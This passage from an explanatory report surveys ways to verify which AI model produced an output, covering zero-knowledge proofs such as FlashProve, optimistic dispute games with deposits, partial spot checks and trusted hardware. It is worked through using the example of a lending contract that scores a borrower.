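Between matrix multiplications, a model applies functions that are hard to express with only additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which turns the scores of candidate tokens into probabilities. Quantization also adds a rounding step, because multiplying two numbers with a scale of 100 gives a result with a scale of 10,000, which the prover has to reduce to the original scale.

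Proof systems handle these steps with lookup tables. An 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, so anyone can list every input with its correct output in advance, and the prover only has to show that each pair in its record is in the table. For rounding, suppose the prover divides 1,847 by 100 and records 18 with a remainder of 47. Field arithmetic confirms that $18\times100+47=1{,}847$, and a table of the integers from 0 to 99 confirms that 47 is an allowed remainder. Without the table, the prover could claim 17 with a remainder of 147.

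A single test can cover millions of lookups. The verifier supplies random numbers, and the prover uses one of them to merge each pair into a single value $f_i$ and each table row into a value $t_j$. The prover also counts how often the record uses each row, $m_j$. For another random number $\beta$, the following should hold:

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\beta-f_i}=\sum_j\frac{m_j}{\beta-t_j}.$$

If a pair is not in the table, the left side contains a fraction that no term on the right can match, so the two sides differ for almost every $\beta$. The verifier then checks the sums using the sum-check protocol.

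### Removing the conversation

So far, the verifier has chosen the random numbers during the exchange. A contract cannot take part in such an exchange, and the operator would have to repeat it for every new checker. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic, named after the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, solves both problems by having the prover hash everything sent so far and use the result as the next random number. Nobody can predict the hash, so the prover still has to fix each claim before learning how it will be tested.

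However, if a false claim passes once in 97 times, a dishonest prover can keep changing an irrelevant detail and hashing again, and expect to succeed after about 97 attempts. Real systems therefore use very large fields and repeat some tests. FlashProve targets 128-bit security, so a forger would need about $2^{128}$ attempts (a 39-digit number).

The verifier recomputes the hashes, checks the sums, and opens the commitments at a few of the resulting random places. It also confirms that the input and output are the ones in the request. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). "Succinct" means that checking the proof takes much less work than the original computation.

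### How the cost fell

Producing the proof has always taken the most computation. In 2023 the startup Modulus Labs tested the proof systems of the time and found that the best could prove the output of a network with about 18 million weights in about 50 seconds on a powerful rented server. In 2024 the zkLLM system handled a language model with 13 billion weights, taking about 15 minutes per proof, according to *Verifiable AI Inference*, a developer's survey (dcolley, 2026). In 2025 Qu, Sun and colleagues wrote in *zkGPT* that existing systems still either did not support language models or were very inefficient.

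Later figures are hard to compare because developers measure different things on different machines. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on one processor core, but the preprint doesn't describe how the test was run. In 2026, NanoZK's developers reported checking a proof for one layer of a model in 24 milliseconds, with proofs about 70 times smaller than those of the older tool EZKL. Both results matter to the verifier, but neither includes the time needed to generate a proof, which is longer than the time needed to check it.

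On 11 August 2026 the company Attestable announced $20 million in funding and reported that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical, which it said people had considered impossible. Its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens, enough for a long contract or a few source files, and requires matrix multiplications to use whole numbers. Attestable describes both limits as temporary. It tested the system on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and labelled the benchmarks alpha results.

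Bing-Jyue Chen, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described at a 2026 workshop how several groups had, over two years, narrowed the gap between running a model and proving its output. The organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### FlashProve

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the most detailed evidence of how far the cost of these proofs has fallen. Its developers come from Anthropic and several other institutions, including the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a defense against routing services that secretly swap models and attackers who tamper with replies.

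They tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain specialized sub-networks called experts. For each token, such a layer runs one of 128 experts plus one that all tokens share, so a token uses about 17 billion weights. The prover's work grows with those 17 billion weights, not the full 400 billion. The proof also shows that the model picked the right expert each time, without revealing the choice.

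Before answering requests, the operator spends about 39 minutes on one H100 preparing the commitment. A user downloads about 6.5 MB once and then one proof per request. The 232 GB of weights don't fit in the GPU's 80 GB of memory, so the software keeps them in main memory and sends them to the GPU in pieces.

With one H100 and 24 processor cores, the system proves about 110 tokens per second. Each proof covers 1,024 tokens and takes up 18.78 MB, thousands of times the size of the text itself. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The verifier doesn't need a GPU or the model's weights.

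The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the user's prompt, according to 孙 (2026) in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, which draws on the project's technical report. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt and confirmed that it was the model's highest-rated choice. In a second test, the proof checked every token of the reply, and the proving time did not measurably change. Counting only reply tokens, the speed was about 39 per second. One proof can therefore cover a whole reply if the prompt and reply together fit in the window.

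The extra tokens add so little work because the prover feeds the finished text through the model in one pass instead of generating the reply again. The proof has to cover that pass anyway, and the pass produces the ratings at every position, so checking one more reply token adds only a comparison at the end.

Batching also greatly reduces the proving time per request. One request alone takes about 58 seconds to prove, while 24 together take about 223 seconds, or a little over 9 seconds each. Batches of 64 are slightly faster per request, but Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that, according to the project's performance guide, they are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

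According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, only one system, VerInf, had proved a run of Maverick before FlashProve, and it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Its proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. 杨 credits FlashProve with a 5,500-fold speedup, roughly 14.3 hours divided by 9 seconds. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than an H100, so part of that speedup comes from the hardware. The roughly 5,000-fold reduction in proof size does not depend on the machine's speed.

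Proving still takes far more compute than running the model. The team ran the same requests on eight H100s with vLLM and found that a batch of proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. 孙 specifies that this comparison uses the time vLLM needs to read the text in one pass. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time than reading the same number of tokens, so the true multiple is probably lower for requests with long replies.

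### What FlashProve cannot yet do

The most obvious limit is the 1,024-token window, which holds roughly 750 English words. Ana's 500-token record fits, but a bank statement or a sizable program would not.

The whole-number arithmetic may cause more trouble in practice. The team converted a public 4-bit version of Maverick to whole numbers, while the vLLM servers in the comparison ran an 8-bit floating-point version. The two versions will sometimes pick different tokens, so an operator who answers with one and proves with the other will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply. The lending contract can avoid this by committing to the whole-number model from the start and accepting any accuracy lost to rounding.

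The proof in the main test also applies only to greedy decoding (temperature 0), because it shows that the chosen token had the highest score. If a service samples its tokens, a proof would also have to cover how the software used an agreed seed to choose each one.

One commitment covers about 16 million requests. The limit probably exists because every proof opens a few places in the encoded weights, and the random values that hide the weights eventually run out. A single H100 would take more than four years to reach the limit, but a service with a thousand of them would reach it in under two days. The operator also needs a new commitment whenever the model changes.

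Because proving is slow, FlashProve sends the user the reply first and the proof later. A user could therefore act on a tampered reply before discovering the tampering, and if the reply leaked secrets, a later proof can't undo that. This matters less to a contract, which can wait for the proof. Ana would wait one to a few minutes, far less than the week that objections can take when others re-run the model.

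Anyone can also see the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement and size of its layers, because FlashProve hides only the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) observed that no earlier method combined a hidden architecture with fast proving and very small proofs, and proposed a framework intended to do so. A company that wants to keep its architecture secret would need such a system.

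### What the Lean proofs cover

Proof systems are easy to get wrong, and a subtle mistake could let a forger convince every verifier. Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard for people to audit. The team therefore stated the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a mathematical argument. According to 杨, the Lean files make up 95.2% of the project's repository, nearly 400 MB.

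The team proved that the protocol is complete, sound, and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest proof passes, soundness means that a false claim almost never passes, and zero knowledge means that the proof does not reveal the weights. The team also wrote a second verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. That verifier is slow, so users would normally run one written in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct but does not prove it.

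Pogorelec also notes, and Anthropic acknowledges, that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express what "secure" ought to mean. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from a blockchain auditing firm, raises the same concern about AI-written proofs in general, arguing that as AI makes proofs easier to write, the hard part becomes choosing the right statement to prove.

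The prover has no formal guarantees, but this matters less for the lenders because soundness holds however the prover behaves. A bug in the proving software can't make a correct verifier accept a false score. It could produce proofs that fail or don't hide the weights properly, and the operator bears most of that risk.

### Fitting the proof into a contract

A person can download the 18.78 MB proof and check it in 17 seconds, but an Ethereum contract cannot. Ethereum charges at least 16 gas for each nonzero byte of data sent with a transaction, so sending the proof alone would use about 300 million gas, enough to fill five blocks. Checking it on one processor thread also takes longer than the interval between two blocks.

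The verifier is a program, so the usual solution is to run it on the large proof and produce a second, much smaller proof that the verifier accepted. The contract checks only the small proof, along with the model's commitment, a hash of Ana's record, and the score. Anyone can produce the small proof, because no one can make a valid one from an invalid large proof.

Engineers often use Groth16, which the cryptographer Jens Groth published in 2016, for the small proof. Its proofs are at most a few hundred bytes, whatever the size of the computation, and a contract can check one using a little over 200,000 gas, less than half a percent of a block's gas limit. But users have to accept new assumptions. Groth16 needs a one-time setup for each program that involves secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them all could forge proofs. Developers usually spread the setup among many participants,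 so that it is secure if at least one of them destroys their share. Buterin classes this as a 1-of-N assumption.

Groth16 also relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, and researchers already have doubts about BN254, the curve Ethereum contracts commonly use. FlashProve relies on hash functions and should withstand quantum computers, but compressing its proof with Groth16 would remove that protection.

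Compressing a FlashProve proof would also take a lot of computation. FlashProve uses the BLAKE2 hash function, which was designed for ordinary processors and is awkward to express in field arithmetic. If the verifier hashes most of the 18.78 MB proof once, 128 bytes at a time, the second proof must cover about 150,000 runs of BLAKE2's core step. Developers who plan for compression usually choose a hash function that suits the field, or shrink the proof in several stages.

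*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a method that cuts a model's computation into small segments, proves each one, and merges the proofs until only one remains. The final proof's size and checking time stay the same however large the model is, as a contract requires. The paper describes the method as able to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but that is a weaker claim than a finished proof of such a model.

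For small models, the last step of checking a proof on-chain is already routine, and EZKL can generate a contract that checks its proofs. For a model the size of Maverick, there is no clear public record of anyone compressing a proof and having a contract accept it. FlashProve's release contains the prover and the two verifiers, but no program for this step. The main obstacles are probably cost and engineering, because Starknet, which runs on top of Ethereum, already settles its transactions there with proofs from the same hash-based family.

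### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof sent to the lending contract shows only that the score came from the weights behind a particular commitment. Someone still has to say which model that commitment belongs to. As with the audits of resellers, customers can check a reseller against the vendor's published commitment, but they must trust the vendor to have committed to the advertised model.

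The proof also covers the entire input the operator used, so the verifier has to know all of it. An operator that adds secret instructions to each prompt would have to disclose them, or commit to them separately and extend the proof to cover that commitment. The zero-knowledge property hides the operator's weights from the public, but the operator still has to read Ana's records to run the model.

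A proof covers only the runs that the operator chooses to prove. 孙 describes one of Anthropic's proposed uses, in which a company proves before releasing a software update that a model searched the code for at least a million tokens and found no security flaw. Such a proof would show that the search took place, but not that the code is safe or that the company hadn't hidden another search that did find a flaw. Regulators would have a similar problem if they asked for proofs that a company's chips were answering users and not training a stronger model. The proofs could account for the answers, but the company could still be training on other chips.

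The lenders' largest remaining question is whether 27 was a good estimate of Ana's risk. The operator could run the committed model on a few thousand past loans and prove how often its scores matched what the borrowers later did. This would be evidence of the quality of the same weights used to score Ana. The lenders would need to choose the loans after the operator had committed to the weights, because an operator that knew the loans in advance could have trained the model on them.

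## Re-running the computation: disputes, spot checks and deposits

Proving scores requires the operator to do extra computation for every one, including the many that nobody doubts. With FlashProve, that came to about 72 times the GPU time of an ordinary run. Re-running the model takes only about as much computation as the first run, and it is necessary only when someone wants to check a score. Optimistic verification takes advantage of this. The operator posts Ana's score along with a deposit, and the contract accepts the score unless someone challenges it within a fixed period, called the challenge window. Challengers also post a deposit, which they lose if the challenge fails. If it succeeds, the contract discards the score, slashes the operator's deposit and gives the challenger part of it.

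Arbitrum and Optimism settle their ordinary transactions this way, and *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI models. The method requires a contract to decide who is right about a computation far too large for the contract to run.

### The dispute game

The contract can decide because every disagreement begins at one step. A program runs as a long sequence of simple instructions, each of which slightly changes the computer's memory. If the operator and a challenger start with the same model and input but get different scores, there must be a first instruction after which their memories differ. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed in 2013 how a referee with little computing power can find that instruction by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the run.

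In opML, the challenger begins each round by posting a hash of the memory halfway through the disputed part. The operator says whether its own run had the same hash at that point. If it did, the disagreement begins in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The table shows a game over a run of 16 steps in which the operator cheated at step 11.

| Round | Both agree after step | They disagree after step | Challenger posts the hash after step | Operator's reply |
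|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 8 | same |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | different |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 | same |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 11 | different |

The two sides now agree about the memory after step 10 and disagree about it after step 11. The contract runs step 11 itself, and the operator loses if the result matches the challenger's hash.

A cheating operator gains nothing by lying in its replies. An honest challenger posts only correct hashes, so the disputed part always starts with a correct state the operator has accepted and ends with a correct state it has rejected. When only one step is left, the contract runs it and gets the state the operator rejected, so the operator loses. A dishonest challenger loses because the last step doesn't produce the state they posted. Anyone who stops replying loses when their time runs out.

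A dispute over a run of $n$ steps takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. For $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, that is 40 rounds, and doubling the length of the run adds one more. Scoring Ana's 500-token record with a model of 7 billion weights takes about 7 trillion multiplications and additions. If each counts as a step, a dispute over the scoring would take 43 rounds.

The contract can run the last step without the whole memory because each posted hash is the top of a Merkle tree. The parties send only the instruction, the few values it uses and the 27 hashes that connect each value to the top.

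Playing the whole game over single instructions would be slow, because both sides would have to run the model on a simulated processor that cannot use a GPU. The simulated processor in opML can also address only 4 GB of memory, while the 7-billion-weight Llama model that Conway and colleagues used takes up about 26 GB. They therefore split the game into two phases. The parties first find the disputed operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and can use GPUs for this. They then search only that operation's instructions by repeated halving, loading data as they need it. This lets the model run on an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory. Conway and colleagues estimate the speedup with a formula but report no experiments that test how well the game works for large models, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of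 Inference*.

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, the client gives the same job to two or more providers at the outset, and a dispute begins only if their answers differ. The providers send the referee a hash for every operation in the model. The referee finds the first mismatch in one pass and re-runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation of the whole model. If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts the honest answer. Verde also handles training, where the providers first find the training step at which they diverged. If they saved 20 checkpoints, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training to find it.

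The referee in Verde can be the client's own computer. Arun and colleagues left a smart-contract referee to future work, partly because Ethereum contracts have no built-in arithmetic for fractions.

### When honest machines disagree

The dispute game relies on two honest runs producing identical results, which ordinary GPU software doesn't guarantee. An honest operator could therefore lose its deposit to an honest challenger with a different GPU.

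Conway and colleagues avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic, which loses some accuracy, or software that imitates fractional arithmetic identically on every machine. Verde introduces RepOps, a library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. RepOps made a Llama model with 1 billion weights 58% slower on one data-centre GPU (an A100) and 218% slower on an older, smaller one. A Llama model with 8 billion weights ran 98% slower on a larger A100. Two providers that each take twice as long together use about four times the GPU time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs took at least 10,000 times as much computation as an ordinary run. FlashProve has since narrowed the gap sharply, but re-running still takes much less computation.

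RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and on a single GPU, while commercial services usually spread large models over many GPUs and use 16 bits or fewer. The newer repeatable kernels, which can reduce speed by as little as 4%, may remove much of the overhead for operators willing to standardize their setups.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) set a tolerance for differences between the results of honest machines. They ran each model on four types of Nvidia GPU with 50 inputs, recorded how far apart the results were after every operation, and tripled the largest differences to get the tolerance. A challenger may start a dispute only if the operator's results fall outside it. The models have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, so repeatedly halving the run finds the disputed operation in 11 to 13 rounds. Splitting the run into 12 parts each time takes about three rounds.

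The operator's normal run was 0.3% slower on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Posting a result used about 227,000 gas, roughly as much as checking a compressed cryptographic proof, so the savings come from work done off the blockchain. A full dispute used about 2 million gas, and the challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of one run.

A contract cannot re-run the last operation, because even a single matrix multiplication is too large. If the operator's error is large, the challenger can demand a proof that the result lies within the worst rounding error that the arithmetic standard permits. That limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured differences for language models. Yao and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B by nudging its intermediate values within the limit, and changed the next token in up to 2.4% of attempts. For smaller errors, a small committee re-runs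 the operation and votes, using the measured tolerance. No attack succeeded under that tolerance, even when the researchers tripled it. Checking arithmetic is easier than judging whether an answer is right, but most of the committee's members have to be honest.

The danger to the lending contract may be greater than the attacks suggest. On Qwen3-8B, the failed attempts moved the gap between the two tokens' ratings by about 0.8 points on average under the strictest tolerance, and by more than 2 points under the loosest. They failed because the tokens they aimed for started at least roughly 18 points behind. If a model is almost equally inclined to answer 30 or 31, a dishonest operator could probably push it to either answer while staying within the tolerance. The contract's designers could make that less rewarding by raising the required collateral a little with each point of the model's answer,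 instead of by $3,000 at a single threshold.

### Cheaper partial checks

Checkers who don't have the resources to re-run every request in full can test part of a run instead, or feed the finished answer back through the model.

In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the operator runs the model normally and commits to every intermediate value. The checker then picks one value in the last layer at random. The operator reveals that value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The checker recalculates the chosen value, picks one of its inputs at random, and repeats the check on that input, continuing back to the prompt. The resulting path passes through every layer. Testing isolated values works less well, because two versions of a model often behave almost identically in their early layers and differ mainly in the late ones.

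For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the operator needed 5.8 milliseconds to make the commitment. The revealed data was about 3.4 MB, and checking it took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same desktop computer, the proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run and 2.36 seconds to check the proof, though its proofs are only 183 kB.

Anchuri and colleagues designed the test to catch a provider that runs a different model, and it did this well in their experiments. It distinguished the chat version of Llama 2 from the base version, and none of the forged records came close to passing. But if an operator changes only one value in a layer of $N$ values, the test catches the change only if the random path crosses that value, which has a probability of at most $1/N$ for one path. Llama 2's layers have at least 4,096 values, so the chance is 0.024% or less. Checking more paths raises the chance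 but also increases the amount of data.

The operator must not be able to predict the path. Deriving it from a hash of the operator's own messages, as zero-knowledge proofs do, is risky here because the operator could easily retry until it got a harmless path. Anchuri and colleagues regard a secure version without a live checker as an open problem. On a blockchain, the contract could choose the path using random numbers that become public only after the operator has committed. The revealed data also includes weights, so the test suits open models better than secret ones.

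*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the reply itself as evidence. The operator and the checker agree in advance on a seed for the random choices. The checker then feeds the reply through the model the operator claims to have used and compares each token with the one it would have picked. When both sides are honest, more than 98% of the tokens match. Where they differ, the checker measures how far the operator's token scored below its own choice, because rounding usually swaps only tokens with close scores.

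Evidence of this kind accumulates over many tokens. With about 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly that an operator had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate data in 8 bits instead of 16, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the operator also sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, two tokens are enough to catch the 4-bit version. But a fingerprint alone doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because an operator could write anything and then run the model over it.

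The method is weaker when honest operators use different hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of GPU for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they could not reliably detect that an operator had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 until they gave more weight to rare large differences. Ana's score is only a token or two long, so the method could not show that it was wrong, but it could show that the operator had been running the wrong model on thousands of loans.

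*VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines partial checks with deposits. One machine runs the request and commits to its internal values. A verifiable random function (a random draw whose fairness anyone can check) then picks several other machines, which run the finished reply through the model in one pass and compare values at randomly chosen points. Any checker that finds a mismatch can challenge it, and a zero-knowledge proof settles any remaining disagreement. The protocol is therefore secure if at least one checker is honest, and it doesn't need the proofs when most are honest.

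Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the GPU time of the original run, because a model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text token by token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a speed advantage of only three to five times in practice, which would raise the share to between 20% and 33%. The share depends on how fully the operator uses its GPUs while writing, so 1% is probably the best case.

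Another method works only when the operator cannot read the prompt. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026), the user hides three extra tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt. The user already has the correct model's stored ratings for the tokens that could follow them. In the tests, honest runs differed from the stored ratings by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale, while altered models, even those given only one extra step of training, differed by at least 471. The user has to trust whoever prepared the stored ratings. Running a model on encrypted data is also slow, although in the paper it was about 15 times faster than the zero-knowledge system used for comparison.

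### How large the deposit must be

If checkers examine only some requests, a dishonest operator will sometimes get away with cheating. The deposit has to make that a bad bet. Let $g$ be the operator's gain from a successful cheat, $p$ the probability that someone catches it, and $S$ the deposit. An operator who succeeds gains $g$, and one whom a checker catches gains nothing and loses $S$. On average, cheating brings in $(1-p)g-pS$, so it fails to pay when

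$$p\,S>(1-p)\,g,\qquad\text{or}\qquad S>\frac{1-p}{p}\,g.$$

If checkers catch 1% of cheats, the deposit must be 99 times the gain from cheating. An operator who saves $0.01 per request by serving a cheaper model needs a deposit of about $1, while one who could divert a $1 million payment by changing one output needs a deposit of $99 million.

| Chance of catching the cheat | Deposit needed to deter saving $0.01 | Deposit needed to deter diverting $1 million |
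|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.99 | $99 million |
| 10% | $0.09 | $9 million |
| 50% | $0.01 | $1 million |
| 99% | $0.0001 | about $10,100 |

The small cheat is also easier to deter because a cent is worth stealing only if the operator does it many times. If each cheat has a 1% chance of being caught, checkers have a 63% chance of catching at least one in 100 cheats, and over 99% in 500. The theft of $1 million happens once, and it may require only a tiny change to the run, which a single random path through Llama 2 would catch at most once in 4,096 tries. The deposit would then have to be about $4.1 billion.

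Yao and colleagues use a slightly different condition. An operator that runs a cheaper model keeps the saving even if it is caught, so the deposit must exceed the saving divided by $p$. At 1%, the threshold is $1.00 instead of $0.99. They also subtract from $p$ the probability that an honest operator loses its deposit by mistake, because that risk makes honesty less attractive.

Large deposits make false alarms expensive. Yao and colleagues saw none in 1,000 honest runs, but there would be more than a one-in-three chance of that result even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if checkers examine one job in 100 and false alarms are not overturned, an honest operator would lose its deposit once in 100,000 jobs on average. With a $99 million deposit, the loss would average $990 per job. Locking up $99 million for a week also costs about $95,000 at 5% interest, nearly a tenth of the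 payment the deposit protects.

For large payments it is therefore far cheaper to raise the chance $p$ of catching a cheat than to raise the deposit. In a dispute game, one person who checks every large payment before the contract releases it brings $p$ close to 100%, but it is difficult to get someone to do the checking.

### Who checks when cheating is rare

If deposits work, operators almost never cheat, so people who check their work almost never find anything and have no reason to keep checking. Once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

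Conway and colleagues describe it with a simple model. Checking a result costs a validator $C$, catching a cheat earns a reward $R$, and failing to catch one costs the validator $L$. If the operator cheats with probability $p_c$, a validator who checks earns $p_cR-C$ on average and one who doesn't loses $p_cL$. Checking is worthwhile only if

$$p_c>\frac{C}{R+L}.$$

If checking costs $0.001 and $R+L$ is $1, an operator can cheat on slightly less than one request in 1,000 and no self-interested validator will check. In the model's equilibrium, the operator cheats on exactly one request in 1,000, and the validator checks with probability $(g+C)/(g+S)$. For a gain of $0.01 and a deposit of $1, that probability is 1.1%.

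In this equilibrium, a larger deposit doesn't reduce cheating. Raising the deposit $S$ from $1 to $100 makes validators check about a hundredth as often, and the operator still cheats on one in 1,000 requests. Cheating becomes rarer only if checking gets cheaper or more rewarding, for example if the challenger's reward grows with the deposit.

One solution is to penalize validators who don't re-run the computation. In the attention challenge, which opML borrows from earlier work on blockchains, the operator first publishes only a hash of its own address and the answer. Each validator hashes the answer with its own address. If the result falls below a certain number, the validator must respond on the blockchain or pay a penalty. Only a validator who knows the answer can tell whether it has to respond. If a validator has to respond with probability $p_t$ and the penalty is $G$, checking is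 worthwhile as long as $p_tG$ exceeds the cost of checking, $C$, even if the operator never cheats.

Conway and colleagues calculate that this adds only about $0.002 per request. They assume that a check costs $0.001, a response costs $1 in gas, and the validator has to respond once in 1,000 requests and deposits $1, on which the interest is 0.1%. With these figures $p_tG$ only equals $C$, so the real penalty would have to be slightly higher, and each additional validator adds to the cost.

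The lending contract would also have to hash more than the score. There are only 101 possible scores, so a validator could hash each one with the operator's address and find the one that matches the published hash without running the model. Hashing the program's entire final memory would prevent this.

VeriLLM makes checkers commit to their verdict and to the internal values they computed. The contract then picks which positions they must reveal, so a checker who reported "correct" without doing the computation would have nothing to reveal and would lose money. Machines also receive checking requests and ordinary requests in the same form, so they usually cannot tell them apart. Yao and colleagues instead propose random audits, which users pay for through their fees, and also let anyone raise a challenge.

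### Collusion and the challenge window

These schemes make validators do the calculation but can't force them to report what they find. An operator planning to divert $1 million could offer each validator a share to stay quiet. The usual answer is that only one validator needs to be honest. If each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being dishonest, at least one is honest 99.9% of the time, according to Conway and colleagues. That figure assumes they act independently, but the same company could control all ten. Arun and colleagues add that providers should not share a data centre, since a fault there could give them all the same wrong answer. In Verde, the referee can accept a false result if every provider the client picks is dishonest.

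Letting anyone challenge a result makes bribery much harder, because the operator can't know whom to pay. But challengers need the model's weights and the input. Anyone can get both when an open model runs on a public payment history. If the model is a company secret or the input is private, like Ana's salary records, only the few parties with access can object.

Committees are easier to corrupt than open challenges because a majority decides. An attacker who controls a fifth of the machines in a network will have a majority on a randomly chosen committee of five about 6% of the time. An operator that expects to be caught may also challenge itself from a second account to win back the challenger's share of its own deposit. The contract should therefore destroy part of every slashed deposit, and only that part counts toward $S$ in the deterrence condition.

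The challenge window has to be long enough for an honest challenger to notice the result, re-run the model and get a first transaction onto the blockchain, even if attackers flood the network or bribe validators to exclude that transaction. Re-running takes seconds or minutes, so most of the window is a safety margin. *Fortytwo* (2025) concludes that the usual one-week window rules out most practical applications.

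Dishonest challengers can also delay a correct result. In opML, if nine of ten validators are malicious and each starts a dispute that lasts a day, the result is delayed by nine days. Each of them loses a deposit, but a rival of the operator might be willing to pay for the delay.

Conway and colleagues propose shortening the game by having the parties post several midpoints per round and ending it with a zero-knowledge proof of a long stretch of steps. With 15 midpoints per round and a proof that covers $2^{20}$ steps, a dispute over $2^{40}$ steps takes 5 rounds instead of 40. They suggest this could allow "almost instant confirmation", but it speeds up only the dispute, and the contract still has to give people time to start one.

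Ana doesn't have to wait, though. Someone who has re-run the model and confirmed the score could pay her the $10,000 at once, for a small fee, and collect the loan money from the contract when the window closes. That person takes on the risk of a mistake. This works because the loan is fixed once the contract has the score. It doesn't help when the contract must sell falling collateral immediately.

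### Shared deposits and the state of the networks

New services struggle to attract deposits as large as these calculations require. EigenLayer, a system on Ethereum, lets people who have already staked money to secure Ethereum pledge the same money to other services, each of which can slash the stake under its own rules. This is called restaking, and it lets a small AI service start with a large deposit behind it.

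The same deposit may then have to deter several thefts at once. Suppose that $100 million secures 20 services, that an operator could steal $10 million from each, and that any theft is certain to lose it the whole deposit. Stealing from one service would gain the operator $10 million and lose it $100 million. Stealing from all 20 together would gain it $200 million and still lose it only $100 million. The deposit is ten times the amount at risk in any one service but only half the total. A service can avoid this problem by requiring a part of the deposit that no other service can slash. EigenLayer introduced such reserved shares with its slashing rules in 2025. A reserved share protects the service, but it is no cheaper than an ordinary deposit of the same size.

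By the spring of 2026, some of these designs were in use. According to dcolley, Verde was running on Gensyn's main network from April. EigenAI was issuing its signed receipts. ORA, the company behind opML, offered a service that a contract could call directly and that returned the result after the challenge window.

*Fortytwo* reports that ORA's service had processed millions of requests without a successful attack. That record is hard to interpret, because successful cheating would look the same as honest work if nobody checked most of the requests, and no one has a reason to attack a request that moves little money. The network's developers could get better evidence by posting wrong results under ordinary accounts and counting how many someone challenges in time. That fraction would be a direct estimate of $p$, which every deposit in these systems depends on.

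## Trusted hardware and its certificates

The lending contract could also rely on the processor that scored Ana's loan. Some server chips can run software in a protected mode called a trusted execution environment (TEE). This mode should stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The chip signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the software. A contract can check the certificate in one transaction, and the model runs at close to its normal speed.

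TEEs can also keep Ana's salary records secret from the operator, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot do. But Ana and the lenders have to trust the hardware, and in 2025 researchers forged its certificates with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### How the protection works

The owner of an ordinary server controls its operating system and its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Both can read the memory of any program on the machine. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that neither has. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP, and an older Intel technology, SGX, protects only a single program.

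Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's confidential computing mode starts the GPU in a protected state and encrypts its traffic with the CPU and with other GPUs.

### One certificate from start to finish

Suppose the operator has a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. The operator publishes the source code of everything that will run inside the TEE, including the program that serves the model. Anyone can build the software from this code and hash the result. The contract's developers store that hash in the contract.

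When the protected machine starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads, and the result is called the measurement. If the operator has changed even one line of code, the measurement won't match the stored hash.

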